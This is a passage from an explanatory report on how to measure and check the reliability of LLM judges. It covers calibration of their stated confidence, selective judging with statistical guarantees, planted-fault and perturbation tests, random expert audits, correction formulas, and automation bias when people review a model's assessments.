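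Poor calibration is the easier problem to fix. Someone with enough checked findings might find that those the model rates at 90 are right about 75% of the time, and convert its numbers to match. But Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that any conversion that keeps higher numbers above lower ones leaves the AUROC unchanged. If a model is as confident in its wrong findings as in its right ones, no such conversion will separate them.

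*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) asked GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, to choose the better of two chatbot answers. The model agreed with the majority of human annotators on 72 percent of comparisons. Its stated confidence was too high, with a calibration error of 21.5 points, and barely distinguished right choices from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Its answer probabilities were just as overconfident but separated right from wrong somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.64.

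### How overconfident are LLM judges?

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured all three kinds of confidence on JudgeBench, the same 350 comparisons with objectively correct labels that Norman and colleagues used. The researchers ran each judge ten times to measure the third kind. The table shows five of the 14 judges. Accuracy is from the test with stated confidence, and the other columns show calibration errors in percentage points.

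| Judge | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Answer probability | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 12.1 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | not available | 34.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 45.1 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0% | 47.4 | 53.5 | 54.3 |

Repeating the question did not solve the problem. For nine of the 14 judges, agreement between runs was a worse guide to whether the judge was right than the confidence it stated. GPT-4o, for example, repeated its mistakes. Its majority verdict was right about half the time, but its runs agreed about 97 percent of the time on average if it was overconfident at every level.

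The size of these errors is doubtful, because some of the accuracies are strangely low. Mistral Nemo was right on only 20 percent of choices between two answers, when guessing would give 50 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39 percent, though it did far better on JudgeBench in the test by Norman and colleagues. Tian and colleagues don't explain the low scores. They may have counted a verdict as correct only if the judge chose the same answer in both orders. That standard is stricter than the one the judge's confidence refers to, so it would exaggerate the overconfidence.

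Hsiao's test includes newer models and a task closer to checking a finding against a design document. The judges decided whether 2,700 texts were faithful to their sources and stated their confidence. With the basic prompt, all the judges in the table had a balanced accuracy between 80 and 84 percent.

| Judge | Calibration error, basic prompt | Calibration error, extended prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 4.1 |
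| GPT-5.4 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1 | 11.2 |

Newer models were not consistently better calibrated. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.4 did worse than the much older GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than its predecessor.

The extended prompt included a warning that the model had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue for both answers before deciding. The warning produced most of the improvement in calibration, while arguing for both answers barely changed the calibration error on its own. Together they lowered balanced accuracy by 1.8 points in the older models and raised it by 0.7 points in the newer ones. A warning like this is easy to add and worth including, but it can improve calibration just by making the model state lower confidence, which doesn't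 necessarily help to identify the wrong judgements.

GPT-4o's stated confidence was off by 39 points on JudgeBench and by 8 points in Hsiao's test, so one calibration figure can't describe a model on every task. The difference is likely due to difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models answering general questions were 88 percent confident on average but 79 percent accurate, and that overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. Stated confidence may be least reliable on difficult judgements, where people most want a warning.

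An accurate model isn't necessarily well calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models on general questions, and the most accurate was not the best calibrated. When Afrin and Shihab had model judges state the probability that an answer was correct, eight small open models averaged a Brier score of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.232, only slightly better than 0.25.

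*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Terra was, overall, slightly more confident when its error was larger. In an August 2026 test, the model read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice, each weighted differently, and predicted how often each side would come up in 100 rolls. The correct answers were known exactly. The model's average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the descriptions had no useful information, and 15 when they gave away nearly everything and its predictions were almost perfect.

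The model may have understood the question differently from Lail. Without any information about a die, an even split is the best prediction, and the model could be very sure of that while knowing that the prediction was probably wrong. Evaluators should therefore define exactly what the confidence number means, for example "the chance that an experienced architect would accept this finding".

### When the experts are split

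So far we have treated each judgement as either right or wrong, but experts often disagree. One of Le Dac's two raters gave a database risk a 5 and the other gave it a 1. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that measuring calibration against the majority answer is a mistake when raters disagree.

Suppose ten experts appraise each of 50 trials, and every time six say "high" and four say "some concerns". If a model answers "high" with 60 percent confidence, its confidence exactly matches the share of experts who chose that answer. But its answer matches the majority on all 50 trials, so the usual calculation would rate it as underconfident by 40 points. A model that answered "high" with 100 percent confidence would get a perfect score, even though four of the ten experts disagreed with it on every trial.

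The alternative is to compare the model's probabilities with the share of experts who chose each answer. That requires several independent ratings of each artefact, which few collections have.

Whether a model's confidence is justified also depends on whose agreement it is predicting. The members of Gandhi and colleagues' panel gave the same RoB 2 rating only 70 percent of the time before they discussed their differences. A model that was 95 percent confident that another such reviewer would agree with it on a typical trial would be overconfident, even if it had read the trial perfectly. The same confidence could be justified if it referred to the panel's final rating.

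Lail separates two reasons a model may be unsure. Experts may disagree, or the model may not know what they would say. A model that gives two ratings 50 percent each could be in either situation. Asking more experts helps if the model doesn't know their views, but if the experts disagree, it only confirms the split.

To test whether this distinction is useful, Lail took 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and had GPT-5.6 Terra predict how the labels would be divided. A statistical model then estimated how much of the uncertainty was ignorance. Adding a fixed number of human labels to the pairs with the most estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for the pairs with the most total uncertainty. But the much simpler rule of choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far removed 14.3. The distinction is sound, but this test doesn't show that estimating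 ignorance is worth the extra effort.

### Accepting some judgements and passing on the rest

Even badly calibrated confidence can be useful if people check what it means before relying on it. This is the idea behind selective judging, in which the evaluator accepts the model's more confident judgements and passes on the others. The method in *Trust or Escalate* works like this:

1. Collect cases that people have already judged. Jung and colleagues used about 500 in their main tests.
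2. Have the model judge the same cases and record its confidence in each.
3. Decide how much disagreement with people is acceptable, say 10 percent, and how much risk of missing that target is acceptable, say another 10 percent.
4. Start with a very high confidence threshold. Among the cases above it, count how often the model disagreed with people, and calculate how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be.
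5. Lower the threshold step by step for as long as this upper limit stays within the target.
6. Use the lowest threshold that passed. Accept new judgements above it, and pass the rest to a stronger model or a person.

The upper limit in step 4 keeps a threshold from passing by luck. If the model disagreed with people on 5 of the 100 cases above a threshold, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9.1 percent, which is below 10 percent, so the threshold passes. With 8 disagreements, the observed rate is still below 10 percent, but the upper limit is about 13 percent, so the threshold fails. In the example with 100 findings, a quarter of the most confident findings were wrong, so no threshold would pass and people would have to check everything.

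The guarantee can be written as:

P(model agrees with people | confidence is above the threshold) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement, and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. The procedure finds a threshold that keeps disagreement at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. With both set to 10 percent, if many teams each collected their own labelled cases and followed the procedure, at least nine in ten would get a threshold that keeps disagreement at or below 10 percent.

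Jung and colleagues checked this by repeating the procedure 1,000 times on summaries of online posts, each time with a different random split between labelled and new cases. They used three judges, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. If a judge wasn't confident enough about a case, the case went to the next stronger judge. The procedure met its target of 90 percent agreement in 90.8 percent of runs, and the judges accepted 55.7 percent of cases. Trusting GPT-4-turbo whenever its confidence was at least 90 percent met the target in only 42 percent of runs.

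The guarantee holds even when confidence scores are poor, but fewer cases then pass the threshold, which leaves more work for people. To get better scores, Jung and colleagues showed the model a few earlier choices by one human annotator and asked it to predict that person's next choice. They did this for five annotators and averaged the probabilities. On the chatbot comparisons, this reduced GPT-4-turbo's calibration error from about 22 points to 9.5 and raised its AUROC to 0.72.

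It is better to set a confidence threshold for the model than to let it decide when to abstain. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that models failed to abstain even as the penalty for wrong answers increased, although their confidence contained information they could have used to decide.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the average of all accepted judgements, so it can hold even when serious errors are concentrated in a small group. Suppose a model accepts 200 of its own risk-of-bias ratings, 190 for sound trials and 10 for trials with serious problems. If it rates all 200 "low", it agrees with the experts 95 percent of the time but detects none of the problems. For this kind of evaluation, it would be safer to set a separate threshold for "low" ratings, using enough labelled trials with known problems.

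The guarantee also covers only agreement with people, not correctness. If the experts who labelled the cases all made the same kind of mistake, the accepted judgements may contain it too.

Passing doubtful cases to another model may not help much if both models make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers. They gave the items from 84 of its most confident errors to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These judges repeated Jev's wrong answer 96 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if their errors were independent. Most of the errors were on items where the human raters had disagreed, so some of the answers may have been defensible.

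Sending Jev's low-confidence cases to these judges improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. It also saved money, because Jev is much cheaper.

### When new artefacts differ from the labelled ones

The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases and the new ones are independent random draws from the same source. Suppose a company sets its threshold using a set of reviews, 80 percent of them about ordinary web applications and 20 percent about control systems for machines. Above the threshold, the model is right 96 percent of the time on web applications and 70 percent on control systems, or 90.8 percent overall. If half of next year's reviews are about control systems, the overall figure drops to 83 percent with the same model and threshold, and the change may not be visible in the confidence scores.

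Some changes do little harm. Jung and colleagues set thresholds using answers from one group of chatbots and applied them to answers from others. The judges still met the target in more than 90 percent of runs, though they accepted somewhat fewer cases. But this was a fairly mild change, because the kind of task was the same.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested a related method that removes doubtful claims from a model's answer so that a chosen share of the remaining claims should be true. The method's guarantee was not robust when the labelled claims came from a different source than the new claims.

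Afrin and Shihab tested how well corrections to a judge's stated confidence carry over between eight kinds of task, including arithmetic, summaries and computer code. They fitted a formula on one task and applied it to another. With Platt scaling, a common formula, the corrected confidence had a worse Brier score than the original in 34 percent of 448 transfers. When they instead used 16 labelled answers from the new task to fit a simpler formula, which moves all the confidence values towards or away from 50 percent, the score was worse in only 9 percent.

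They also prove that no method can guarantee good calibration without either labels from the new task or further assumptions. Suppose the model gives every new finding the same score, and either a quarter or three quarters of the findings could be correct. The scores are the same in both cases, so any corrected confidence must be at least 25 points off in one of them.

More recent methods have not removed this limitation. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) produces a range for each rating, such as 3 to 4 out of 5, which should contain the human rating a chosen share of the time. It leaves open how to handle changing data. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) offers guarantees for choosing the best of several answers, but it also requires labelled cases that resemble the new ones. Anyone using such a threshold should therefore label some new cases regularly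 and reset the threshold whenever the model, the prompt or the type of artefact changes.

### Confidence in architecture reviews

No published test of models on architecture reviews appears to have measured whether a model's stated confidence shows which of its findings are wrong. Capilla and colleagues did not ask Copilot how confident it was in its findings, and Kakran and colleagues don't report any confidence scores. Copilot did score the severity of the risks it identified, but those scores don't measure confidence, because a model can be confident that a risk is minor.

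In a simple test, a model would state the chance that an architect who knows the system would accept each finding. Architects would then judge the findings without seeing these numbers. If Le Dac's tool had recorded its confidence, the raters' scores for its 47 findings would have been enough for a rough measurement.

Setting a threshold with a guarantee is harder. With both limits at 10 percent, the guarantee requires at least 22 accepted findings with no disagreements. A company would need labelled findings from many separate reviews, because findings about the same system aren't independent. For example, if the model misunderstands how the database works, that one mistake could make five findings wrong.

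When a model lists the risks it finds in an architecture, even excellent confidence scores would cover only the listed risks, so they couldn't alert a reviewer to one the model overlooked. An RoB 2 appraisal rates every domain, so an overlooked problem still appears as a "low risk" rating, and low confidence in that rating could alert a reviewer.

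## How can wrong judgements be found without redoing the evaluation?

Five checks can find many of a model's wrong judgements while taking much less expert time than a second full evaluation. Each check catches different errors, so a model can pass one and still be unreliable.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each finding to a passage in the artefact | Invented or irrelevant evidence | Problems the model never reported |
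| Plant known faults | Kinds of problem the model tends to overlook | False alarms |
| Change one detail of the artefact | Judgements that ignore the facts they should depend on | Errors that have nothing to do with that detail |
| Ask a second model | Oversights by one model | Errors that both models make |
| Have experts audit a random sample | Errors of any kind, including those all models share | Rare errors, and mistakes the experts also make |

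### Tracing findings to the artefact

The easiest check is to require the model to quote a passage for every finding. A program confirms that the passage is in the artefact, and a person then decides whether it supports the finding.

This would have exposed a common error in reviews written by two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested them on 165 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Half of the reviews based on the text alone described figures that the models had never received.

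A model can cite a passage that exists in the text but is the wrong one. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, had GPT-4o mini summarise the claims and results of research papers and point to the passage each summary was based on. Three researchers checked a sample and found that the model had picked the wrong passage in 12 percent of cases.

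Some correct findings cannot be supported by quoting a passage. For example, if a model reports that the online shop has no plan for a failure of its payment provider, the model can only list the sections it searched. A person can then check the finding by searching the documents for the provider's name.

The model's working notes can sometimes reveal problems that tracing misses because the model never reported them. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a review system that keeps a log as it reads. In a test on 115 papers, each with one deliberate flaw, the system reported only 27 percent of the flaws. It had noted some of the others in its log but left them out of the final review.

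### Planting known faults

A tester can measure what a model overlooks by putting faults into a copy of an artefact and counting how many the model reports. The tester knows what these faults are, so no expert has to review the whole artefact.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several general models and two commercial review tools between March and June 2026. GPT-5.5 did best, catching 71 errors, while the commercial tool Reviewer3 caught 30. The first set of errors had been too easy, so Litvak made subtler ones, partly by deleting information, such as the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

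Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions. In an ATAM architecture review, an important decision that nobody has made yet can be a risk, so a tester should delete some things from the design documents as well as changing others.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8 percent of the errors with a single prompt, and 71.6 percent when a program led it through each paper passage by passage and kept a running summary. An error counted as caught only if GPT-5.5 quoted the altered passage and a second model agreed that the comment described the planted error.

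The share of errors caught varies widely by kind of error, which the average doesn't show. With the passage-by-passage program, GPT-5.5 caught 85 percent of the errors in experimental design or analysis but only 47 percent of small changes to formulas and numbers. A company that cares most about wrong capacity figures should therefore plant errors of that kind.

The instructions also affect how many errors a model catches. The two models Alharbi tested caught 12.1 percent of 145 planted errors when the prompt only asked them to review the papers, and 22.2 percent when it also told them to check numbers and claims against the tables and figures.

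Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, one model wrote the errors and another filtered them, so the errors may be ones that models detect easily. The researchers checked 40 of the errors by hand and judged 33 valid, two not errors and five unclear, so some of the reviewing model's apparent misses may not have been real errors.

These tests also don't measure false alarms. A tool that objected to every sentence would catch nearly every altered one. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 without extra reasoning made 704 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many were right. Nguyen and colleagues have some evidence from a public website where people can have papers reviewed, where users voted against 283 comments and an LLM judge classified 109 of those as false alarms. But users voted on only 2.5 percent of all comments, so the overall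 rate of false alarms is unknown.

A planted-fault test can roughly estimate how many real problems a model has missed. Suppose a tester plants 20 faults in copies of the online shop's documents and the model finds 14, or 70 percent. It also reports 21 other problems, which the architects confirm are real. If real problems are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 21 / 0.7 = 30 in total, so the model missed about nine. But with only 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 percent, which puts the total between 24 and 46. Litvak suggests a similar calculation for each type of error, but that calculation fails for types that no system catches.

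### Changing one detail

A tester can also change the facts behind one of the model's judgements and ask it to judge again. If the change is irrelevant, such as renaming the shop's web servers, the model should still report that the database is too slow for the sale. If the tester changes the load test result from 1,200 transactions per second to 2,000, the database can handle the 1,500 that the scenario requires, and the model should no longer report the risk. If it still reports the risk, it isn't using the load test figures.

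The test needs both irrelevant and decisive changes. A model that always gives the same answer would pass a test with only irrelevant changes, and so would a model that changes its answer after any edit if all the changes were decisive.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested how seven LLM judges responded to edits when judging whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. People decided which edits changed the correct verdict. The judges changed their verdict after only 31.9 percent of those edits, but kept it after 94.5 percent of the others. They were better at noticing edits that made a claim cover more cases than edits that made it sound more certain, such as removing the word "may".

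These figures depend on the cut-offs applied to the judges' graded scores. The researchers chose cut-offs that kept the verdicts stable under at least 90 percent of irrelevant edits. Other cut-offs could catch more of the decisive edits but would also produce more unwarranted changes of verdict.

Alharbi's test shows that testing a model only with irrelevant changes can be misleading. Adding prestigious or obscure affiliations to the papers hardly affected the scores. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave an average of 7.43 without affiliations, 7.44 with prestigious ones and 7.38 with obscure ones. Someone who tested only this would have judged the model fair and not discovered that it missed most of the planted errors.

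Dycke and Gurevych compared two kinds of edit on 133 papers, using twelve review systems built on older models such as GPT-4.1. Some edits broke the paper's reasoning, for instance by presenting a correlation as a cause. Others changed only the spelling, grammar or layout. None of the systems became significantly more critical after the edits that broke the reasoning than after the edits to spelling, grammar or layout.

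This doesn't prove that the systems never noticed the broken reasoning. Dycke and Gurevych compared overall features of the reviews, such as the score and the share of positive statements. These varied a lot even after harmless edits, so the comparison could easily have missed one relevant comment. To show that their test worked, they included an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw, and this reviewer passed. But it reworded the same review each time, so its reviews probably varied much less than those of a real system. The systems in the *ProReviewer* test did report some flaws from the same collection.

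Software can produce many such edits. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes tests that combine edits meant to reverse the verdict with changes in formatting or wording that should not affect it. A person should check at least some of the edits, because a rewording can accidentally change the correct answer.

### Asking a second model

A second model can find problems that the first one missed. In Litvak's test, all the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, while the best single system caught 71. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, six models together caught 83.3 percent, while the best single model caught 71.6 percent. Adding models also makes the list of comments to check longer. The eleven systems in Litvak's main results made 3,641 comments on ten papers, including duplicates.

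A second model is much less useful for confirming a judgement. In a September 2026 test, Rao and Callison-Burch found that three LLM judges repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors. The researchers later found the same problem with a similar model, Perplexity's Decider. On Decider's most confident errors, 86.5 percent of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with about 48 percent expected if the errors were independent.

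More expensive judges from the same three companies still repeated 94.8 percent of Jev's confident errors. Combining the verdicts of several judges was never clearly more accurate than using the best single judge.

On all seven sets of graded ratings in the study, the judges (Jev and three LLM judges) agreed more with one another than with the human raters. For a set of student essays, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and raters. Anyone who saw only the first figure would have overestimated how well the judges matched people. Nearly all the judges graded the essays lower than the raters did, so they may have lacked conventions that the raters knew. If so, another model with the same instructions would make the same mistake.

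Disagreement between two models is a good reason to check a judgement more closely, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. When several models apply the same criterion to the same short text, they may all misread it in the same way. Models can still complement each other when they search a long paper for problems, because one may notice a fault that another overlooks.

### Choosing a judge without reference answers

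Organisations often have no expert ratings when they choose a judge. In October 2026, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, proposed a way to narrow down the candidates before experts get involved. They tried it on two small models trained to coach dental hygiene students. Five LLM judges scored 1,200 of the models' answers on seven criteria, and the researchers worked through these steps:

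1. Decide which qualities a judge can score at all.
2. Look for missing, invalid or constant scores.
3. Compare each of three locally run judges with two commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A local judge stays in if it agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other on most criteria.
4. Check whether any judge favours models related to it.
5. Check whether the choice of coaching model depends on the judge.
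6. Have experts grade answers independently and compare their grades with the judges'. The researchers have not done this yet.

The simple checks showed that something was wrong with some of the scores, and they didn't require a dental expert. GPT-6.1 Sol gave every answer full marks for following instructions in four of the six groups of answers. Another judge, Granite-4.2-30B, gave answers that had run on until they hit the length limit an average of 0.98 out of 1 for relevance, compared with 0.99 for the other answers, even though most of the overlong answers contained repeated, unrelated or made-up text.

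The third step is weaker. A local judge passes a criterion if the test detects no difference from the commercial judges' agreement, so a smaller, less precise test is easier to pass. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that failing to detect a difference doesn't show the judges are equivalent. The commercial judges may also be wrong in the same way.

In the study, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39 answers for invented claims that none of the other four judges flagged. These may be real errors that the other judges missed, or they may be false alarms. A majority vote would dismiss all 39, but agreement among the judges can't settle which explanation is right. That takes experts, so the researchers plan to include these answers in the expert review.

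### Auditing a random sample

In an audit, experts judge a random sample of the items the model judged, without seeing its answers. Of the five checks, only an audit can directly estimate how often the model is wrong on real artefacts.

An audit sample must include items the model did not flag. In the 50-trial test by Gandhi and colleagues, checking only the 17 trials that ChatGPT-o3 rated high-risk would have revealed none of the six high-risk trials it missed.

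*Edit Recommendation* (2026) describes an audit in which a person checked 50 cases that an LLM judge had accepted as matches and 50 that it had rejected, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The person's verdict matched the judge's in 93 of the 100 cases. The judge had voted three times on each case, and in the four cases with a split vote, the person agreed with the majority only twice.

When one group is much larger than the other, an audit of equal numbers has to be weighted. Suppose a model rates 1,000 trials and flags 100 of them. Experts check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged trials, and find ten wrong flags and two missed problems. The model was wrong on 12 of the 100 audited trials, but its overall error rate isn't 12 percent:

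- Among the 100 flagged trials, 20 percent of the flags are wrong, which makes about 20 false alarms.
- Among the 900 unflagged trials, 4 percent are missed problems, which makes about 36.

The model is therefore wrong on about 56 of the 1,000 trials, or 5.6 percent. It correctly flags about 80 trials and misses 36, so it detects about 69 percent of the problems. The number of missed problems is very uncertain because it comes from two cases. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to about 120.

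An audit that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the model's error rate. If the error rate is p, the chance that n random cases are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 5 percent, this chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 percent, for 60 cases. In general, if n random cases contain no errors, the error rate is below roughly 3/n with 95 percent confidence. The limit is therefore about 5 percent for 60 cases and 1 percent for 300. If the experts find one error among the 60, the limit rises to about 7.7 percent.

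A random audit can miss serious problems when they are rare. If only ten of the 1,000 trials have a serious problem, a random sample of 60 will contain none of them more than half the time. Auditors should therefore take extra cases from the groups where they expect such problems, and weight the results as above. Planted faults can also help, because the tester decides how many there are.

In an architecture review, auditors can look for risks that the model missed by picking a few scenarios at random from the utility tree, having an architect analyse them from scratch, and comparing the results with the model's. This redoes a small part of the evaluation, but missed risks cannot be sampled directly because the model never listed them.

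### Correcting the share of flagged items

Sometimes people want to know how common a problem is, rather than which items have it. A research team may want to know what share of the trials in its field have a high risk of bias. The model's share of flags is usually wrong, because it leaves out missed problems and includes false alarms. If the team knows the model's detection rate and specificity, it can correct for both:

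true share = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (detection rate + specificity − 1)

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, trace this formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to a 1978 article on medical screening tests. The share of items the model flags equals the share that are real problems it catches plus the share that are sound items it wrongly flags. Solving this equation for the total share of real problems gives the formula.

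In the 50-trial test, the flagged rate was 17/50, or 34 percent. The detection rate was 5/11 and the specificity was 27/39:

(0.340 + 0.692 − 1) / (0.455 + 0.692 − 1) = 0.0323 / 0.1469 = 22 percent

This necessarily equals the share that the panel rated high, 11 of 50, because the detection rate and specificity come from the same 50 trials. The match therefore isn't evidence that the method works.

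The formula becomes useful when the team applies it to new trials, but here its estimates would be very unstable. If the model flagged 37 percent of a new batch instead of 34, the estimate would jump from 22 to 42 percent. If it flagged 31 percent, the estimate would drop to 2 percent. The swings are this large because the formula divides by 0.147, which multiplies every change in the flagged rate by almost seven. In a batch of 50 trials, one or two extra flags would raise the flagged rate by two to four percentage points.

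The detection rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 11 trials. If it were 4/11, the same flagged rate of 34 percent would give an estimate of 58 percent. For a much better model, with a detection rate of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, a three-point change in the flagged rate would move the estimate by only 3.5 points.

Error rates measured in one setting can also be wrong in another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had an LLM judge, Mistral Large, mark two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's uncorrected marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind. The correction increased the error because the judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's.

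Fiedler recommends reporting the detection rate, the specificity and the denominator of the formula with confidence intervals. If the denominator is close to zero, people should make weaker claims rather than look for a correction that gives a more favourable result.

### Prediction-powered inference

A more general approach, called prediction-powered inference, doesn't need the detection rate or the specificity. Experts judge a random sample of the items and the model judges all of them. The experts' sample shows how far the model's average is off, and the remaining items make the estimate more precise:

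estimate = experts' average on the sample + λ × (model's average on the other items − model's average on the sample)

The original method sets λ to 1. Suppose a team has 1,100 trials, and experts rate a random 100 of them and find 22 high-risk. The model rates 34 of the same 100 trials high-risk, and 36 percent of the other 1,000. The estimate is 22 + (36 − 34) = 24 percent. A three-point change in the model's share on the other 1,000 trials would move the estimate by three points.

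The method also works for average scores and comparisons between two groups. A newer version, PPI++, sets λ according to how well the model's judgements predict the experts' ratings. If they predict them poorly, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the experts' ratings.

The table shows how much this matters. It gives the approximate margin of error (95 percent confidence) for the estimated share of high-risk trials. In each case, the true share is 22 percent, experts rate 100 trials and the model rates another 1,000. The figures are calculated with Chen and colleagues' formulas. The weak model has the error rates from the 50-trial test, and the strong one has a detection rate of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent.

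| Method | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' 100 ratings alone | ±8.1 points | ±8.1 points |
| Correction by detection rate and specificity | ±66 points | ±6.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±12 points | ±5.5 points |
| PPI++, best λ | ±8.1 points | ±5.0 points |

The team would do just as well if it ignored the weak model's 1,000 ratings. With the strong model, PPI++ gets as much precision from 100 expert-rated trials as the team would get from about 260 without the model's ratings.

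None of these methods identifies which trials the model got wrong. They also require the experts to rate a random sample of trials. If the experts rate only the trials that the model flagged, or only the easiest ones, the correction will be wrong for the rest.

The correction is needed even when an LLM judge agrees well with experts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that statistical tests on uncorrected LLM scores too often find differences that don't exist. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when agreement was almost perfect, probably because when a judge makes little random error, even a small bias looks statistically significant. In one demonstration, researchers could have published a false result even though their judge had "substantial agreement" with people.

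As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests that a model is worth using if the squared correlation between its judgements and the experts' is above 0.4, and too poor if it is below 0.2. The strong model in the table scores about 0.69 and the weak one about 0.02. Arawjo's software does not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 expert judgements.

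## What changes when a person reviews the model's assessment?

An expert who reviews a model's assessment can correct its mistakes, but may also accept some of them or stop looking for problems the model missed. In one controlled experiment, developers who started from a model's review of a program found no more of the planted faults than developers who reviewed the program without one, and they saved no time.

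### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine didn't flag the problem.

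Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Suppose a model rates a trial "low risk" for missing data although a fifth of the patients dropped out. An expert with automation bias finds the model's reasons plausible and accepts the rating. An expert affected by anchoring checks the numbers and sees a problem, but only changes the rating to "some concerns" because that already seems like a large correction. The same expert would have chosen "high risk" without seeing the model's rating.

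Omissions may be the greater danger in an architecture review. If a model's list of risks for the online shop leaves out the payment provider, an architect who works through the list may never ask what happens when that provider fails.

Experienced reviewers can also be misled by wrong suggestions, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The AI product didn't exist, so the experiment measured how people respond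 to supposed AI advice, not how often a real system misleads them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians. That group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with error-free advice, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without the model, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

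The timing of the model's answer also matters. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an August 2026 study by Xu and colleagues. Nearly 800 people judged skin conditions with the help of an AI tool that explained its reasoning. Experienced physicians' accuracy held steady even when the tool's advice was wrong, but they deferred to it more when they saw its answer before forming their own.

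### Code reviews that started from a model's draft

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review short programs containing planted faults. Some worked unaided, and some started from a review by GPT-4, now an old model. Others received a list of every planted fault, which the researchers wrote but presented as AI-generated. Each condition produced 24 reviews.

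| Starting point | Planted faults found | Issues in the final review | Average time | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% (median) | 7.7 | 42 minutes | 3.5 |
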